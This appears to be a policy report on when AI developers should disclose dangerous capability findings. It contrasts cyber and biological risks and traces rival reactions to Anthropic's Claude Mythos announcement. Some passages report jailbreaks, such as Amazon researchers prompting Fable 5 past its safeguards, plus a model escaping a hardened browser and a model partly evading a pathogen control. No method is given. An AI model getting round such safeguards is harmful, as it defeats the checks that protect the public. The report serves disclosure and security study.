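The third row has a historical counterpart. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson, at Columbia, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a nuclear reactor. German scientists already knew that a chain reaction might be possible, so $k$ was close to 1. The Columbia physicists reluctantly agreed to keep the measurement secret. The Germans then wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon would not work, and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), thinks that publishing the number might have changed the course of the war.

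The formula uses a single $k$, although a rival can know that a capability is achievable without knowing that its own model has it. Many companies that have distilled a stronger model are probably in this position. If the chance that the rival knows the first fact is 0.8 and the chance that it knows the second is 0.3, the warning is worth $0.7 \times 4 = 2.8$ and the harm from encouragement is $0.2 \times 6 = 1.2$. With $S$ and $M$ as in the top row, the net value rises from 1.6 to 3.6.

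The formula also treats $S$ and $M$ as independent of everything else, but a rival that doesn't believe the warning won't adopt the safeguards, and a rival that has stolen the method loses nothing if the sender withholds it. The formula ignores time as well. The best open-weight models now trail closed ones by only months, so a rival that knows nothing today may know soon, and a disclosure only brings that date forward. The formula assumes a single recipient, but a public post reaches rivals for whom $k$ is nearly 1 and criminals for whom it may be close to 0. Finally, the sender has to guess every number, and it has a commercial interest in some of the guesses.

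### When several developers hold the same finding

The formula assumes that the sender controls the secret. But several developers could find the same ability within weeks of one another, and outside testers and governments might also know about it. Any of them could make it public.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) showed that when several parties can each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on its own judgement, somebody takes the step more often than is best, even if they all care only about the common good. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winner is the bidder who valued the item most and so may well have paid too much. When several parties hold the same finding, the one most willing to reveal it decides for all of them, and is likely to be the one that most underestimates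 the harm.

Suppose five developers hold the same finding, which would do more harm than good if published, and each has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking it would do more good. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one of them publishes is $1 - 0.84^5$, or about 58%. If they vote and abide by the majority, the chance of publication is about 3%.

In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wanted to keep from Germany any evidence that splitting a uranium nucleus releases neutrons, because those neutrons might sustain a chain reaction. Fermi thought secrecy was absurd, but he agreed to abide by the majority and asked *The Physical Review* to delay his group's paper. Weart recounts that Niels Bohr and two leading British physicists agreed to the plan, and a laboratory in Washington promised to hold back its future papers. Only Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris still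 had to agree, but it replied in early April that it would publish. Its paper appeared on 22 April, and within weeks scientists in Britain and Germany were urging their governments to look into uranium.

Joliot's team had several reasons for publishing, some of them self-interested. It feared that others would publish first and that it would then struggle to raise money for research on nuclear power. It also thought that a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. But the team also published partly because it mistakenly believed that the secret was already out. An American news service had wrongly reported that a group in Washington had made the French discovery first. In terms of the formula, the team had overestimated $k$. The error is probably an overestimate in many such cases, since a party that thinks everyone already knows has the least reason to keep quiet.

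Gregory Breit, who set up the committee that censored American papers from 1940, addressed the fear of losing credit by promising authors that their withheld papers would eventually appear with the original dates. The usual remedies for the unilateralist's curse are voting, consulting the rest of the group first and deferring to them, according to an entry on the EA Forum.

Not everyone accepts that the curse is a serious problem. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay that defends people who act without permission, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support a rule of conforming to the group. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse does not afflict every group of agents, because those who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. A developer in the example could reason that the other four have the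 same finding and have not published it, which is strong evidence that it should not publish either.

That reasoning is sound only if the other four kept quiet because they thought disclosure would do harm. AI companies also have commercial reasons to say nothing about an unreleased model, and silence meant to protect a company's lead isn't evidence that the company thinks disclosure would be harmful.

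## Why biological and cyber findings differ

A rival that learns a model can break into browsers has learned of a capability it could sell, whereas almost nobody would buy a model's ability to talk a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. Defenders can also respond faster to cyber findings, because a software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, while even the fastest new vaccines have taken most of a year.

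Biology has two columns in the table below because a model can help novices do what experts already know how to do, or do work that only a few experts can. Anthropic's two biological thresholds follow roughly the same division.

| | Cyber: finding and exploiting flaws | Biology: helping novices | Biology: matching scarce experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain for a rival company | A product, since customers pay to have their flaws found | Almost none | A product for drug makers and laboratories |
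| Gain for a rival state | Spying, attack and defence | Little, if it has its own experts | Possibly a weapons programme it could not otherwise staff |
| Can defenders repair the weakness? | Yes, one flaw at a time | Partly, by screening DNA orders and preparing drugs and vaccines | Less, because the pathogen may be new |
| How fast? | Days to months | Months to years | Months to years, or never |
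| Who could misuse it? | Many people, because a computer is enough | Many could try, but few could finish the laboratory work | Few people, but skilled and well equipped |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Often, at a cost | Not once a contagious disease spreads | Not once a contagious disease spreads |

### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Computer security has a standard way to share dangerous information, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder of a flaw tells the software's maker in private, and publishes only when a fix exists or a deadline has passed. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that handles such reports, sets out six steps:

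1. A finder discovers the flaw.
2. The finder reports it to the vendor, the organisation that makes the software, or to a neutral coordinator if necessary.
3. The vendor checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
4. The vendor writes and tests a fix, usually a patch that replaces the faulty code.
5. The finder, the vendor or the coordinator publishes the flaw and the fix.
6. Users install the fix.

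Everyone involved keeps the flaw secret during the embargo, the period between the report and publication. This gives the vendor time to fix it, and the deadline stops the vendor from ignoring the report. Anthropic has used a 90-day deadline for flaws that its models find in other people's software, but its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens this from January 2027. The company will then aim to publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, or as soon as a patch comes out. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. Anthropic will usually wait 30 days after a patch before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

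### Whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders

Attackers read the same announcements as defenders. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) summarises several attempts to measure how attackers respond. One study used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited in secret, for 312 days on average. Once the flaws became public, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. Another study, of 138 flaws from 2023 that attackers had used, found an average time to exploit of five days.

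These figures depend on dates that companies rarely publish. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy looked at 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and found dated evidence of a patch for only 16% of them. Many of the exploitation dates were just the days a catalogue listed the flaw.

A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old program with the new one to see what changed. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that patching an unpublished flaw caused a temporary spike in attacks, while patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, found that full disclosure made attacks come earlier and reach a larger share of potential targets than limited disclosure did, especially when people were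 reporting many flaws at once. It did not change the total volume of attacks.

AI has since made such busy periods much busier. In April 2026 Anthropic gave some large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds flaws far better than its predecessors, so that they could repair their own software and open-source code. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese technology firms, which could not get the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they published, and vendors fixed reported flaws about as fast as before. Attackers exploited about 6.5 of each month's published flaws within three months, the same as before the launch. Attackers had apparently not found the extra flaws themselves and did not bother to use them after publication. Such attacks are so rare, however, that the data can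 rule out a doubling but not a smaller rise, and attackers had only a few months to adapt.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why publishing software flaws often favours defenders. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it reaches many users automatically over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had adopted this conclusion without checking that these conditions hold for AI. Even in security, the conditions do not always hold. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only full remedy was to replace the locks.

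### Why nobody can patch a skill

A patch closes a flaw to every attacker, however skilled, but no equivalent fix removes a model's ability to find flaws. After OpenAI's Astra discovered two zero-days in V8, Google could fix both, but Astra could still look for more. New software flaws also appear constantly, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out.

Developers also cannot easily remove hacking ability from a model. Mosk notes that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the skill came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Moonshot filtered K3.1 Pro's training data, with only a modest effect. A developer can train its model to refuse hacking requests, or limit who may use it, but neither measure affects another company's model.

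Defenders can use the same skill to find flaws first. How much this helps depends on who else has the model and how fast repairs happen. Suppose that defenders come across a given flaw at a rate of $d$ per month and attackers at a rate of $a$, and that users are safe $L$ months after defenders find it. The chance that attackers find the flaw in time to use it is

$$1 - \frac{d}{a+d}\,e^{-aL}$$

The fraction is the chance that defenders find the flaw first, and the exponential is the chance that attackers still haven't found it when the fix is in place. The rates below are invented and assume that access to a model multiplies a side's rate by ten.

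| Who has the model | $a$ | $d$ | $L$ | Chance that attackers can use the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3 | 27% |
| Defenders only | 0.01 | 0.3 | 3 | 6% |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 44% |
| Both, with repairs in two weeks | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 29% |

Defenders are much safer while only they have a model that can find software flaws. Once attackers have it too, defenders are less safe than before the model existed, because attackers can find a flaw before defenders finish fixing it. A disclosure that leads a careless rival to build such a model sooner, or to publish its weights, shortens defenders' lead.

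In practice, software repairs are slow. By 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws that its models had found in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 629, or about 12%. Some reports may have been too recent for a fix. Luta Security, a consultancy, names writing and installing patches as the two bottlenecks, in a post by a co-author of the international standard on handling flaws.

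In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), who coordinates reports for several large open-source projects, wrote in April that the process was "bursting at the seams". He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a language model had found, which would make an embargo pointless. Coopersmith (2026), writing under the same title, replied in May that other maintainers under similar pressure seemed to agree, and gave the Linux kernel as an example. If they are right, secrecy gives maintainers less time than it used to, and quick repairs matter more.

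### What a rival gains from a biological finding

A company that employs biologists gains nothing from a model that helps beginners make pathogens as well as those biologists could, and nobody would pay for that help. A state that wanted a biological weapon would start with its own scientists. But a model that can help a novice with a dangerous virus also contains a great deal of ordinary biological knowledge, which is valuable.

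OpenAI's tests show how close dangerous biological capabilities are to useful ones. For the release of ChatGPT agent in July 2025, OpenAI measured whether the model could spot errors in common laboratory protocols, solve problems in virology experiments and write code to design DNA fragments. Universities and drug companies would pay for all of these abilities. The system card describes one of SecureBio's tests, a set of very hard biology questions, as a harmless proxy for tasks related to biological risk.

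OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. The experts expected it to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most, since those users already had laboratory experience and judgement. Beginners would still need practical skills, and the model's mistakes could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars.

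A developer's choice of words affects what a rival learns. A rival told that the developer's model might help a novice make a known pathogen will probably check whether its own model refuses such requests, but saying that the model plans experiments as well as a senior scientist advertises it.

A rival also loses less business by adding safeguards in biology than in cybersecurity. When Anthropic introduced stricter filters in May 2025, it aimed them at a narrow class of weapons-related requests and expected them to block legitimate requests only occasionally, so a competitor that copied them would lose few customers. In hacking, finding a flaw takes the same work whether the user means to fix it or exploit it, so a filter that stops attackers also stops paying defenders. According to Mosk, both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict high-risk cyber uses in their public models and offer less restricted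 versions to security professionals they have vetted.

A rival state has more to gain from more capable models. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of states with moderate resources. A government with money and laboratories but too few experts would want such a model, and it would learn from an announcement which company had built one. Publicising this finding is much more dangerous than publicising that a model could help novices, though a company might file both under "biology".

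### Slower repairs and worse harm

Vaccines are harder to make than patches. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against, and that there was still no HIV vaccine when they wrote. Scientists developed the first Covid-19 vaccines faster than any before them, but it still took about eleven months from publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the first authorisation. Manufacturers then had to make and deliver billions of doses, whereas copying a patch costs almost nothing.

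Defenders also need to know what to prepare for. A good report of a software flaw identifies the program and the faulty code, but a finding that a model helps novices with biology usually doesn't specify a pathogen, and specifying one could draw attackers' attention to it. Screening DNA orders can work against many pathogens, and the firms that repaired their screening software after Microsoft's warning did so within months. But screening doesn't stop a terrorist who obtains a pathogen another way.

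Far more people could misuse a hacking model than a biological one. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains that an AI can find a flaw, write the exploit and use it without any physical steps, whereas a biological attacker still has to obtain materials and equipment and do the laboratory work. But pathogens copy themselves, so one person with a contagious virus could start an epidemic, while most hackers can do only limited damage. SecureBio thinks biological risks favour the attacker. Companies can restore computers from backups, whereas nobody can recall a virus that is already spreading. Cyberattacks can still do permanent harm, because companies can't recover stolen secrets and patients may die when a hospital's systems fail.

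Biological warnings are also harder to prove than cyber ones. OpenAI could point to a hardened browser that Astra had escaped, but no company can ethically show that its model helps a novice make a weapon. SecureBio also expects dangerous ability in biology to appear along a spectrum rather than at a clear line. On its index of biological ability, some newer models score lower than older ones from the same family because their developers have added refusals, so a rival that compared only the scores could wrongly conclude that the ability had declined.

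These differences suggest sharing the two kinds of findings with different people. Cyber findings are most useful to people who can fix the software, and sharing them with competitors gives them a valuable idea. When a finding concerns novices and biology, few people can fix the problem, so preventing harm depends more on whether other developers safeguard their models. Such a finding also gives those developers little reason to compete to build the capability.

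### The announcements of May and July 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, its third level of safeguards, although it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them, but Anthropic had warned that models in the near future might. The company said it wanted to develop and test the protections before they became necessary, and that it might remove them if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

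The announcement described the safeguards, which included classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, rewards for people who find ways around them, more than 100 security measures, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Anthropic hoped the accompanying report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), would help other companies trying to introduce similar safeguards.

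The announcement said that early tests suggested the classifiers could make the safeguards much harder to get around while using moderately more computing. It left out the results from tests of the model's biological ability, which were in a separate system card. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time magazine that Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons. Competitors therefore got a useful account of the safeguards, but the statement about biological ability was too uncertain to prove much.

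OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that this was the first launch the company had treated this way. OpenAI said its earlier models were "already on the cusp" and that several small improvements could together push a model over the threshold.

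OpenAI published far more about its tests than Anthropic had in its announcement. For example, ChatGPT agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. But OpenAI and its partners kept several sets of questions private. One task tested whether the model could obtain a pathogen by evading an established control, and OpenAI reported partial success in the system card without naming the control. Readers learn that a way around the control exists, which is itself a small attention hazard, but they don't learn what it is.

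The review *ChatGPT Agent* objected that OpenAI did not say whether it had the security controls that go with a High rating. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, presented OpenAI's approach to safeguards as a model for other developers.

The evidence that Anthropic's warning influenced OpenAI is weak, even though their announcements came only two months apart. OpenAI attributed its decision to the progress of its own models. Both companies' models were improving quickly and may have reached the same point at about the same time. Convincing evidence would be a competitor's statement that it had retested, added safeguards to or delayed a model because of someone else's warning, and OpenAI's explanation included no such statement.

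High ratings soon became common. In August 2026 OpenAI was rolling out two new versions of GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, and it treated both as High in biology and cyber. By then a competitor could learn almost nothing from the rating alone.

### Who passes the warnings on

Cybersecurity has better channels for warnings than biology. Each published software flaw has an identifier in an international system, so competitors, governments and researchers can tell that they are discussing the same one. Hersman argues that biology lacks comparable arrangements, and notes that biological attacks are rare and that much of the information about such threats is highly sensitive. A developer may know that its model can help with a dangerous technique but not whether anyone is trying to use that technique, while an intelligence agency may know about the attempt but not about the model's capability. Hersman proposes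 a centre where government and AI companies would combine what they know.

SecureBio wants standard biological tests, run the same way on every model, so that scores are comparable across companies. This would especially help rivals, since each company now defines its own threshold. SecureBio also suggests legal protection for developers that submit their models to independent testing and address the risks it finds.

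Biological and cyber findings differ less when the finding concerns a model rather than a flaw. CERT/CC's procedure assumes a vendor that can repair a particular product, and OpenAI had no such vendor to notify about Astra's general skill. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. A joint warning from competitors is harder to dismiss as one company's advertising, but this one asked governments and security companies to share more information about threats and committed its signatories to nothing. Hersman's example of improvisation, which she calls a "pickup game", is the US government's order in June 2026 to take two Anthropic models offline, and the danger in that case was hacking.

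## How rivals responded to the disclosure of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Within three months a Chinese security company had presented what it called China's version, and in September China's minister of state security named Mythos as a danger to his country. No other dangerous-capability finding has drawn such open reactions from a rival state. It is hard to tell what caused each reaction, because the announcement, China's exclusion from the model and an American export order all came within ten weeks, and at least one Chinese firm was already working on similar tools.

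### What Anthropic disclosed in April

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious zero-day flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post from the same day, gave more exact comparisons. In tests of turning flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers without security training had also asked Mythos Preview to find a flaw overnight and had a working attack the next morning.

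Anthropic held back the model, its training recipe and nearly all the flaws. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Carlini and colleagues described a few that maintainers had fixed and mentioned others only in general terms. They admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify, and partly addressed the problem by publishing hashes of the unpublished documents. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a text, and changing even one letter of the text changes it. When Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that the company already had the same text in April. Until then, nobody can use the hash to learn about the flaw or confirm that it is real. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

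The AI Security Institute's outside evaluation, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, supported the main claim. It described the model as a step up from earlier ones in a field where models were already improving rapidly.

The post also contained information that a rival developer could use. The elicitation method was a short, general request to many copies of the model working in parallel, and a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. Carlini and colleagues described the hacking ability as a by-product of general improvements, which could prompt a cautious rival to test its own models for hacking even if it had never trained them for it, or lead a more ambitious one to conclude that ordinary progress in coding would give it the same ability.

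Anthropic also told foreign governments that the new abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a statement about national power as well as a warning about safety.

How much rivals learned from the announcement depends on which ability they cared about. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds attacks from known flaws. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

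The evidence of an advance in finding flaws was weaker. Serious flaws published by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. A security start-up claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked networking program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. For rivals, the main news was therefore that a model could build attacks far more reliably than before.

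### Who got access

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to defenders under the name Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models, so three of Anthropic's domestic competitors could use the dangerous model as well as read about it. OpenAI was not among the named partners.

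On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

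China had no part in the Glasswing programme. Anthropic does not officially offer Claude there, although many Chinese programmers use it. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions from April, includes an analysis by China-based staff of the consulting firm IDC. They argued that Glasswing's members could find and fix flaws sooner and share what they learned, while Chinese suppliers had to search alone, even though Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals run much of the same open-source software.

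This complaint is partly right. When the maintainers of an open-source program publish a patch, Chinese users can install it like everyone else. But they learn of the flaw later than the Glasswing partners do, and they miss any advice the partners share among themselves. They are worse off with software that only Chinese organisations use, because no Glasswing partner has much reason to look for flaws in it and report them. An American agency with a similar model might look for such flaws and keep them secret.

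### Three models and an export order

News reports often confuse the three Claude models involved in this case.

| Model | Announced | Who could use it in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Glasswing partners |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Any customer, except between 12 June and 1 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Glasswing partners until 12 June, then some US organisations from 26 June |

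Anthropic said at the June launch that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. They differ in their safeguards, though some reports describe Fable 5 as a less powerful version of Mythos. Fable 5 passes requests to a weaker model if they involve hacking, biology or chemistry, or look like attempts at distillation. Mythos 5 lifts some of these restrictions for vetted users, and performs about as well as Mythos Preview or somewhat better. Hersman uses the name Mythos 5 for Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic restricted in the spring.

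Two days after the launch, according to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior US officials that the company's researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that the model should have withheld. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the test.

On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the government's letter as 5:21pm and objects that it included no details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

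Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the one attack demonstration. If so, the order kept from foreigners a capability that a Chinese model already had. Anthropic was defending its own product, though, and *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* gives a different account of the government's motives. It reports that the order followed a dispute over Anthropic's decision to give Mythos access to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that American officials alleged had ties to China.

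On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Fable's new filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests. According to Fortune (2026), commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

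Amazon's report was also a private warning about a capability, and it had a much faster effect than Anthropic's public one. The government could order the models offline within a day, but nothing Anthropic published could oblige a competitor to act.

### China's responses

Chinese commentators mostly believed Anthropic. ChinaTalk's editors found grudging respect in the technology press and little vocal doubt about the model's abilities. A pseudonymous writer in GeekPark, a technology outlet, defended Anthropic's decision not to release the model, and an anonymous security researcher thought it sensible to let large companies check their own systems first.

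Other writers saw a commercial strategy. Cyber Zen Heart, a popular technology account, observed that Anthropic would not let people use its strongest model but was "telling you exactly how strong that model is". Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, imagined Anthropic collecting protection money from companies that shared its values. It also expected that if leading companies stopped selling their best models, developers who were behind would struggle, because they could no longer distil those models or even learn how they solved problems.

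At a closed-door meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company refused. telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report, adds that American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. The exchange alarmed the US National Security Council.

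The most prominent response came on 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Beijing security company 360, presented two AI tools at a conference. Tulongfeng, which Zhou called "China's version of Mythos", searches for software flaws. Yitianzhen automates defence and the response to attacks. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Zhou as saying that such a powerful weapon "cannot be held only by others". He described AI that finds flaws as a national strategic asset, useful both for protecting infrastructure and for gaining an advantage in attack.

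Zhou complained mainly about access, warning of "one-way transparency" if American organisations could scan Chinese systems with models like Mythos while Chinese companies had nothing comparable. Shen (2026) reports in *Mutually assured disruption?* that he called the creation of Glasswing "astute" and told his audience that "you don't even have the qualification to catch a glimpse of Mythos". He compared the model to a nuclear weapon and wanted a Chinese equivalent as a deterrent. Red Hot Cyber's *China responds to the Anthropic Mythos* (2026) reports that he did not base the comparison on the model's capabilities, but Shen quotes him describing a "terrifying change" in the speed and cost of finding flaws.

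360 claimed that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws and that Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them. Reuters could not verify either number. The confirmed flaws are 3% of the total, but that share is weak evidence about the error rate unless we know how many flaws the authorities examined. Zhou conceded that Chinese models were still 20% to 30% behind in basic ability. He said 360 made up for this by combining several models with databases of flaws, human expertise and automated tools.

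Zhou had reasons to exaggerate, since his company sells security products to businesses and governments, and both a frightening American model and a Chinese answer to it help sales. He may have used the foreign news to support something he already wanted, as Shiro Ishii did when he reportedly cited the Geneva Protocol in asking for money for biological weapons. But Zhou also sits on China's top political advisory body, and his claims gave officials a case for spending more on such tools.

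Four days later, ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) reported that security companies and elite state universities were training specialists and building AI agents to counter such attacks. It described the effort as both defensive and offensive. Stan's *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that in August Chinese officials were privately worried that the United States could turn Mythos into an offensive weapon.

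On 13 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a signed article in the journal of China's internet regulator. He cited Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI was making it much easier to find flaws and write malware, which he said put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

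Cyberattack was only one of the six risks Chen listed. He began with threats to the Communist Party's political security, such as rumours that people could fabricate with AI. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen also criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and did not discuss China's own hacking. Chen's article came five days after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, so it may partly have been a reply.

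The next day the regulator released a new version of its non-binding guidance on governing AI, which treats loss of control as a core risk and focuses on AI agents and robots. China already requires companies to register AI services offered to the public and put them through a security review.

### Anthropic's American competitors

Anthropic's competitors in Glasswing used Mythos Preview on their own software. Amazon Web Services reported that the model had helped it improve code in some of its most thoroughly tested systems. This is a clear benefit of sharing the model, but it isn't evidence that Amazon tested its own AI models more carefully.

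OpenAI's closest equivalent to Mythos Preview was GPT-5.5. An early version of Mythos Preview had been about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and some sceptics cited that comparison when they accused Anthropic of exaggeration. The version Anthropic gave its partners was considerably better. Training a large model usually takes months, so OpenAI had probably done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before April and would have released it without the disclosure.

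OpenAI also ran its own programme for finding flaws, Daybreak. DW reported at the end of June that the government had asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. By August OpenAI was rolling out versions of that model in ChatGPT, so any restriction was short. OpenAI later planned to offer Astra's strongest cyber functions only to a few testers, an approach that resembled Glasswing. Anthropic may have set a useful example, but OpenAI had its own test results to justify the restriction and could have arrived at the idea of vetted access independently.

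The June dispute led Anthropic and its competitors Amazon, Microsoft and Google to begin drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The proposal scores each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. The first criterion makes the score depend on rivals' models, because a jailbreak that exposes only what weaker models can already do would rank low. This comparison helps companies decide how urgently to respond, but they could also use it to treat each dangerous ability as normal once another company sells it.

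### Which responses heeded the warning

Some responses to Mythos involved both heeding the warning and pursuing the capability. A rival heeds the warning if it tests, safeguards or delays its own models, or prepares its defences, and pursues the capability if it tries to acquire it or speeds up work towards it.

| Response | Heeding or pursuit | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft and Amazon scan their software with Mythos Preview | Heeding | Anthropic paid for much of the use |
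| OpenAI plans to restrict Astra's strongest cyber functions | Heeding | OpenAI's own tests |
| A Chinese think tank's representative asks for access | Could be either | Intelligence gathering |
| 360 launches Yitianzhen | Heeding | 360's existing business in defence |
| 360 launches Tulongfeng | Pursuit, with defensive uses | Work from before April |
| Chen names two American models | Heeding, in words only | The quarrel over distillation |
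| Moonshot filters security data out of K3.1 Pro's training | Heeding | Draft Chinese export controls |

Tulongfeng is the hardest of these to classify. Finding flaws in Chinese banking software lets the banks fix them, as Anthropic wanted defenders to do. But Zhou openly described the tool as a means of attack too. Chinese law also requires security researchers to report flaws to government agencies, which can use them to break into other systems, according to Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich (cited in Insurance Journal, 2026). A Chinese firm that searches for flaws only to protect its customers may therefore still supply them to the state's hackers.

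One way to tell is to see whether the flaws get patched. If 360 reports them to the companies that make the software, those companies usually publish a patch and credit the finder, which makes users safer. If few of the 3,432 lead to a public patch, 360 may have left them open for the state to use, or many of them may not be real. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* gives a reason for doubt, reporting that 360 claimed credit for a Windows flaw that Microsoft attributes to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea.

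Anthropic presumably hoped that other developers would read the announcement, test their own models and hold them back. None of the Chinese responses in the table is that simple. Moonshot came closest by filtering its training data, but it may have done so because of the draft export controls, and it still released the model's weights.

### Separating the explanations

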